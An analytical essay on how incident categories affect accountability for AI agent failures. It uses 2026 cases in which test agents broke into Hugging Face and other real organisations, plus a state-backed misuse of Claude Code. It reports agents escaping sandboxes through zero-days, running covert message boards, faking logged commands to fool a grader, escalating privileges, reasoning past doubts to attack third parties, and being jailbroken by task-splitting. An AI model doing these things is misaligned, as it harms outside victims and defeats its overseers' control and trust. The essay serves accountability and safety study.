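# How incident categories shape public accountability for AI agent failures

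## What incident categories are and what depends on them

An incident category is the class assigned to an event after a system has failed or caused harm. Older industries assign these routinely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal systems collect data on accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). AI has no universal scheme, and this began to matter in 2026, when AI models under test reached or attacked real third parties' computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that its models had circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the company's own cases as "closer to a harness and operational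 failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stressed that no model had escaped its test environment. These descriptions differ partly because the events differed and partly because each organisation was answering a different question.

### AI agents and how testers examine them

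An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code, using tools or browsing. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, with little human input. Ezell and colleagues use the term "scaffolding" for the code that passes inputs and outputs between the model, its user and its tools. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, an agent with a command line and a network connection can change things on other people's machines.

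Testers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop an agent from affecting anything outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists sandboxing among the research priorities for agents, as a way to contain their mistakes. But isolation can be partial. For example, a tester may cut an agent off from the laboratory's own network but leave it connected to the internet so it can download tools.

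Many tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides secret data, called the flag, on a target machine, gives the agent a fictional scenario, and tells it to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method works. The exercise differs from a real attack in its scope, which is the set of systems the agent may touch and actions it may take.

Publicly released models normally run with safeguards, including classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous behaviour. Testers often switch these off to measure the most a model can do. If a model scores poorly with the filters on, it may lack the skill, or a filter may have stopped it from using the skill. A developer needs to know which, since a criminal may find a way round the filter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing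 severe harm from AI, likewise says that testing without mitigations shows whether a model has a dangerous capability at all, and that the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses get extra advantages because a real attacker may try much harder than they do. AISI gave its agents open internet access for a similar reason, since a capable human attacker would have it.

Switching off classifiers removes a layer of protection just when the tester is asking for an attack. The model's safety training remains, because it is part of the model itself. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is "appropriately contained".

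### Five categories and the questions behind them

Five categories recur in the arguments about the 2026 events.

| Category | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | An event in which an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it | Did the agent pass a barrier? |
| Misuse | An event in which a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm | Who directed the act? |
| Permissive-test artefact | Behaviour attributed to test settings such as open internet access or disabled safeguards | Under what settings did it happen? |
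| Operational failure | An event attributed to mistakes in setting up or running a system | Was the set-up at fault? |
| Misalignment | A model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, including limits it should respect | Was the model at fault? |

The categories answer different questions, so one incident can fit several of them. For example, an agent could break out of a sandbox (escape) that an engineer had built badly (operational failure), during a test with the filters off (permissive-test artefact), after ignoring an instruction to stay inside (misalignment).

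Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. An open internet connection can be evidence of a permissive setting if someone chose to open it, or of an operational failure if it was left open by mistake. Misalignment is harder to establish because it is a tendency, and a single event can suggest a tendency but not prove it. The category can also depend on what the model was aware of when it acted. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and call it a mistake when the system causes harm without realising it. They define knowing very broadly, so that it includes a learned "instinctive" bias. An agent that treats a real server as part of a simulation could be classed as either misaligned or mistaken, and closer study can change the classification. Anthropic later found biased reasoning and recklessness in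 incidents that it had first attributed mainly to operations.

Researchers who design such categories mostly accept that they overlap. Shah and colleagues sort risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and say that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control, which involves both misuse and misalignment. Ezell and colleagues trace an incident from how developers built the agent, through the conditions it met, to an error in what it observed or decided. A factor can belong to two of these stages, and they advise analysts to file it wherever it best helps to find a fix.

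Overlapping categories suit engineers, who can apply several fixes to one event. They work less well for dividing a report into chapters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cyberattacks in its chapter on malicious use and loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions, so an agent that attacks a real company with no criminal behind it belongs in the first by subject and in the second by cause. Overlap is a bigger problem for legal duties, because an event either triggers a duty or does not.

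### What a category can decide

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Openness alone does not meet his definition, since publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his actor can be any organisation, so the definition applies to AI companies with little adjustment.

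A category can affect this relationship at four points.

An incident's category can settle whether the actor has a duty to report it. Laws require reports only of events that meet certain conditions, called a reporting threshold, and California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act set different thresholds. A company whose event falls below the threshold may still publish an account, but it chooses the timing, audience and level of detail. Bovens allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, so a voluntary report can be part of real accountability, but only if it goes to a specific forum that can press for more information.

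An incident's category also suggests who is responsible. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. AI agents make this worse because, as Casper and colleagues observe, responsibility for managing their risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as part of accountability. Choosing a category does some of this, because "misuse" directs attention to an attacker, "operational failure" to whoever ran the system, and "misalignment" to whoever trained the model.

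The category assigned to an incident can determine who investigates it and who learns from it. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social accountability forums, each of which needs different information and applies its own standards. Misuse is a matter for police and intelligence agencies. Security engineers can learn from a misconfigured network and check their own networks for the same fault. Misalignment needs to be investigated by people who can study the model and its reasoning, few of whom work outside the company that made it. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Existing AI incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

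Categories also determine how events are counted. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to certain harms, including harm to property and breaches of legal obligations that protect basic rights. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a hazard. The OECD's public monitor has an entry on the Anthropic tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry would therefore appear in a count of malfunctions but not in a count of misuse. It covers break-ins at three organisations, so the total also depends on whether one counts entries or break-ins.

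### A clear case of misuse

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the best-documented case of someone misusing an agent. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. The company judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

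People directed the campaign at every stage that mattered for classifying it. They picked the targets and built the software framework that gave Claude its tasks. They got past its safety training by splitting the attack into innocent-looking pieces and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. A single step of a real attack can look just like a single step of a test. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work by Anthropic's estimate, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. According to Anthropic's full report, those decisions included whether to move from scouting to active intrusion and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes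 fabricated data, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outside experts doubted parts of this account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to look for the same intruder (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, 2025). *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary listed by the University of Melbourne, made the same criticism. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had actually accelerated or how often people had intervened. The researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure "a marketing stunt" in a post quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The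 day after publication, Anthropic corrected one figure from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately, and agreed that the operation was "not fully automatic". Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. The 80 to 90 percent figure, which the full report applies to "tactical" work, may therefore understate the human share of the whole operation.

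These doubts about how autonomous the agent was and how far anyone can check Anthropic's evidence do not change the category, because misuse depends on who directed the act. If Claude did half as much of the work as Anthropic estimated, the case is still misuse. The label made the attackers answerable for the incident and Anthropic its investigator and witness, although Anthropic could also have to explain how the attackers talked their way past its safeguards.

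### An open connection, classified five ways

Tests rarely come with so obvious a culprit. Suppose a developer hires a contractor to run a capture-the-flag exercise. The developer switches off its classifiers and tells the agent that it has no internet access. An engineer at the contractor forgets to close one outside connection. The agent fails to find its fictional target, searches more widely and comes upon the server of a real shop, with a password that is easy to guess. It logs in and begins copying customer records. Partway through, its written reasoning includes the remark that these customers look real, and it carries on copying. (The case is invented, but an open connection that nobody intended also figured in Anthropic's 2026 tests.)

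The agent left the space that the testers had in mind, but it did not get past any barrier, because the connection was open. This is hardly an escape under the definition above. The shop's owner might reasonably call it one anyway, and would then expect the designer of the sandbox to answer for it.

Whether an incident is misuse depends on who directed the act. This one was not misuse, because the testers ordered an attack on a fictional machine and nobody chose the shop. If the engineer had opened the connection on purpose and pointed the agent at the shop, it would be misuse. The engineer would then be the responsible party, and the police would be a natural forum for holding the engineer to account.

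The settings clearly played a part, since a classifier might have blocked the login. Calling the event a permissive-test artefact emphasises the developer's decision to run without filters. It also implies that customers using the released product face little risk, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

The forgotten connection makes this an operational failure, and the contractor has the most to explain. The developer shares the fault if its staff never checked the contractor's network. But the forgotten connection does not explain why the agent kept copying after noting that the customers looked real. If the event is treated as misalignment, the developer that trained the model is responsible, and closing the connection does not fix the problem, because the same model might behave the same way on another network where someone had opened the connection on purpose.

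So the responsible party shifts from contractor to developer, even though what happened to the shop is the same. Choosing between them requires records that the shop does not have. Its own logs record a login and a download. The contractor holds the network configuration, and the developer holds the transcript with the remark about the customers. Unless some forum can demand that transcript, the developer can describe the event as a forgotten connection, and nobody outside can dispute this.

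## OpenAI's models and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The owner of the invented shop could not see the agent's transcript, but in this case three outside researchers obtained about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. Two of the researchers came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports what the agents did and why. OpenAI is still almost the only source on what its own staff did.

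### A message board in the package server

The trouble started during training two months earlier. OpenAI intended its sandboxes to keep most agents apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch those packages.

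According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on files it could not download. It tried to trick Artifactory into fetching them and failed, but left a file behind. On May 12 another agent, which was missing a protein database file, wrote a note into Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found these notes and added their own, until Artifactory worked as a message board. The agents could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

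By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around then, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access.

In late June the activity spread to ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent is told of a flaw in real software and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. On June 26 agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day a security tool noticed something probing the research network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

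The agents then sent Artifactory so much traffic that it crashed on July 4. Staff investigated, found the administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They removed the shared login, blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for this response. Its own responders had identified the board on June 27, but that information had not reached those leaders.

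### The break-in and the search for a culprit

By July 8 agents were back on the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory and had made a new message board by writing messages into folder names. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of their own passwords, and within hours agents were running commands on those servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process the company's datasets and had copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access that day.

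Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company guessed that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safety training or used an unrestricted, freely downloadable model, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. So for five days the public record described what looked like misuse by an unidentified attacker, and the police seemed the obvious body to hold that attacker to account.

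OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion almost by accident. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack, so OpenAI learned from its own request that it was responsible. Willison (2026) singled out this detail as a favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

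In its July 21 admission, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The July 19 alert did come from inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier.

### The case for calling it an escape

Of the 2026 incidents, this one best fits the definition of an escape. OpenAI had withheld direct internet access, and the agents got it by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. On July 9, an agent that had taken full control of its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then found a way around them through Artifactory. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, a contractor had left the connection open. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, which rules out misuse.

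But the category of escapes does not cover everything the agents did wrong. They built the first message board on a server, using a login that OpenAI had given them. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, JFrog had not designed the server to stop users from communicating. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated but had put no barrier there. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated training run used Hugging Face credentials that they had found exposed online to create a repository on the site. They reached the site through a gateway that OpenAI provided for controlled internet access. This unauthorised use of other people's accounts came six weeks before the break-in and apparently involved no escape, so a count of escapes would leave it out.

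Some critics object to what the word "escape" implies about OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that stories about models going rogue let the company absolve itself while making its products look unstoppable. Khlaaf thinks basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) named two such practices, which were monitoring tests more closely and running them on machines with no connection to an outside network. The second would have removed the route the agents used, though testers would have had to load in advance any software the agents needed. The incident can still be called an escape, since one event can be both an escape and an operational failure.

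### Missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the test without most of the protections in its public products. The classifiers were off, as they often are in tests of hacking skill. The agents also lacked the production system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), which encourages OpenAI's coding agents to stay within bounds. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, was absent too.

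The need to measure skill explains the missing classifiers well enough, but it does not so obviously explain the missing monitoring, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents. It acknowledged in August that these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident.

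OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had already used the behaviour in this incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so the estimate may be too optimistic. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. A tool did raise an alarm on June 27, but the people who investigated it let the run continue.

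### Unsolved tasks and a 100-fold drop

To explain the agents' behaviour, OpenAI reviewed its models' past attempts at ExploitGym and found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of them had solved before the incident. It then checked which tasks the agents had discussed on the message board and found that 93 percent were among those 198, which make up only 22 percent of the benchmark. A task that no model had solved was therefore more than forty times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

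A task that no model had solved was not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22 percent of tasks that no model had solved. The gap may exist because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was right, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag some other way.

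The 93 percent figure is good evidence that the tasks mattered, but weaker evidence about how they mattered. An agent that cannot solve its task also keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the more reasoning they were allowed to do. The figure is also evidence about the operator, because OpenAI had set that allowance, in some cases far above what its customers get. The people who built ExploitGym had also suspected that some tasks were impossible, and the 198 failures were in OpenAI's own results before July, whether or not anybody had counted them.

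It does not clear the model either, because an agent with an impossible task can stop and report that the task is impossible. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the ExploitGym researchers, who saw two rival models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often finish early after judging that a target could not be exploited. The unreleased research model that led the attack rarely gave up, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence.

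The third figure comes from an evaluation that OpenAI created after the incident to measure how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. In experiments it described as preliminary, OpenAI reported a similar drop for Codex, its coding tool, to less than one percent of the level with the kind of simple, generic prompt it uses to evaluate research models.

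OpenAI gives both figures without a baseline rate or the name of the model tested, and by July 25 it had stopped running the model that led the attack. The baseline matters because if a model compromised infrastructure in half of its runs, a 100-fold drop would still leave 50 agents in every 10,000 doing so. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week.

Even so, a drop of that size supports the view that the test settings were a large part of the cause, and that customers face much less risk than Hugging Face did. It also makes OpenAI's choice of settings harder to defend, because telling an agent to leave other people's servers alone takes almost no effort and need not make it worse at attacking its permitted target. But a prompt can suppress a tendency without removing it. If a model stays out of other people's systems mainly when its instructions mention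 them, developers still have a problem to fix in training.

### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

OpenAI filed its July 21 announcement under "Security" and called the event a "security incident during model evaluation" in the title. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used nearly the same words on social media (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The announcement described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It mentioned the need for better alignment, but most of the steps it listed were standard responses to a breach, such as tightening access, getting the flaw patched and investigating with the victim.

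On August 5 OpenAI staff presented the case at Black Hat, a security conference, and one of them called it "a watershed moment for computer security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On August 18 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its AI training for two weeks. By then the company was presenting its new protocols as a way to avoid losing control of models during training. On August 26 OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the capabilities of today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

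The technical report that OpenAI published the same day is calmer. It describes misaligned behaviour "in an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. An outlier gives readers less reason to expect similar events than a warning shot does. The two documents also differ slightly on blame. OpenAI concedes in the blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it says only that they "could have".

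The choice of category had already affected how the company responded. In early July staff treated the takeover of Artifactory as a security incident, so they closed the hole, withdrew the shared login, told the vendor and went back to work. That would have been a reasonable response to an intruder who had left, but the same kind of agents were about to start again with the same goals, and they found another hole within about a day. If staff had classified the event as misalignment, they would have had to ask why the agents had broken in and whether they would try again.

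OpenAI more or less accepts this. It wrote that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a misalignment protocol to its incident plan, with set triggers for escalation and clearer rules about who can stop a run.

### What the outside researchers found

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

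The researchers also corrected OpenAI's July account of the motive, which was that the models broke in to get the test solutions. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

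Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, whether the agents knew what they were doing helps determine whether this was misalignment or a mistake. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking. One of the Hugging Face staff who analysed the attack had noticed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The chains of thought that came out in August make this reading hard to sustain. One agent reasoned that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The researchers concluded that agents generally recognised the attack as out of scope but joined in because they thought it would help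 the group.

The agents' instructions did not excuse them either. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another approach. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI left the prompt out of its technical report, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the limits were.

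In about 7 percent of the transcripts used as evidence, agents had faked some of the recorded commands, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. The cases the researchers found were small tests of a trick meant for the grader, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler fakes.

### The questions nobody put to OpenAI's staff

OpenAI chose June 26 to July 13 as the period the outside investigation would cover, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. That period left out the internal team's sighting in late May and the events of July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

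For those dates, the researchers had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. Both sides agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were.

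An investigation using these questions can trace the incident to the model or the benchmark, but has little chance of tracing it to a decision by OpenAI's staff. For example, none of the seven questions covers the June 27 decision to let the run continue, although it falls within the dates. The questions also don't cover who approved the July 7 restart, what that person knew, or why the monitors did not run on this test.

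OpenAI is not solely responsible for this slant, because METR specialises in how AI agents behave and had proposed questions much like the first six for investigations of this kind. But the agreed scope dropped three of METR's own topics: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The training question is nominally about the model, but answering it would have meant examining the company too.

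OpenAI's technical report describes a training exercise in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one training run. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's report because doing so was outside their remit. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

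The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the model that led the attack. There was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. The researchers state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings.

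OpenAI deserves some credit. It had no evident obligation to give outside researchers access, it invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and it gave them transcripts with the raw reasoning. Without that access, the mistaken account of the motive might not have been corrected. But the researchers could hardly act as a forum in Bovens's sense on the matters they had agreed to leave alone. METR wants future investigators to have more access, including, as The Decoder reported, the ability to search a model's training data for similar incidents. Khlaaf, in comments that the AI Now Institute republished, pointed out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets to protect.

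Other people did question the company. Three days after the admission, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. In a post that Fortune (2026) described in September, Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. By then the company had filed an incident report with the European Commission about a different case, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. California found that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable under its law.

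## Anthropic's contractor-run tests and a revised explanation

OpenAI's admission on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during tests. The company began searching old transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which its model, Claude, had broken into a real organisation's systems. It started notifying the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it had contacted by then had noticed the break-in. In September Anthropic reviewed the same events and classified them differently.

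### Three break-ins over an open connection

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and six of them contained the three incidents. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment that belonged to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, which Anthropic attributed to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and Anthropic said neither company had noticed.

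Claude Opus 4.7's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it failed for about 1,800 actions, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs, and it did not stop in any of the four when it realised the site was real.

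Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It initially wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems, 2026, looked staged. It needed an email address to register a PyPI account. It thought getting one required a phone number and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for it, but eventually found a free email service that worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, after fifteen outside systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's live database.

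The third model was an unreleased one that Anthropic uses for research. The test environment shut down its target machine after 24 hours. The model ran experiments to check whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a sealed replica, and broke into a company that it mistook for another contestant's target. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

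### The case for an operational failure

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" for several reasons. Claude had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. No model had pursued a goal of its own, since attacking a target was the assigned task. The newest of the three models had stopped without prompting. And the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access.

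The argument from belief was the most important one, but it never applied to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic reported in the same post had recognised the company as real in all four runs. For Mythos 5, the argument relied on what the model had written about its own beliefs. Anthropic qualified its explanation by saying that there was no perfectly sharp line between the two kinds of failure, and that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed.

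Press coverage put the incidents in other categories. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* uses "escape" in its headline, although the article describes internet access that Irregular had provided by accident. The summary of Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) described models that "rampage out of control". The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes only the event. Tom Kellermann, an executive at the security company TrendAI, told Nextgov/FCW in a statement carried by Defense One (2026) that stripping guardrails for testing was "inviting systemic risk". He was treating the break-ins as a result of permissive settings.

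The word "escape" is inaccurate because the connection was open, a point that a spokesperson for Irregular also made to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The open connection explains how the models got out, but it has no bearing on whether they should have stopped once they were outside. The headlines about escape, though inaccurate, at least directed attention to the models.

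### A fourth incident

In July, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model saw that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with a command, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness made the command fail and kept the model working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other routes, found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Of the four incidents,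 this one best fits the category of operational failure.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". The total of four therefore depends on Anthropic's severity threshold and on one Claude model's interpretation of what other Claude models had done. Later in September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

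### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

On September 9 Anthropic published a revised explanation, saying the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working at the task even when this could cause harm. The company admitted it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It explained it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

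Anthropic based the change on several experiments. In the simplest, it showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result looked real, and nobody had asked the original. That difference might explain why Mythos 5 did not address whether the results were real in 27 percent of its actions, but it cannot explain why the model described them as part of a simulation in 72 percent.

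Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the PyPI plan, it said yes in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, even though it had seen more evidence that the internet was real. The model was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27 percent versus 13 percent).

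### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

The resampling experiments were the most informative. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence available to it, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

Believing that the target might be real mostly did not stop Mythos 5. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, extra evidence of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced uploads by the original route to zero, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent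 of reruns. Mythos 5 thus needed something close to certainty before it would stop. A model that attacks a target it thinks may well be real is reckless, even if it would stop once it was sure.

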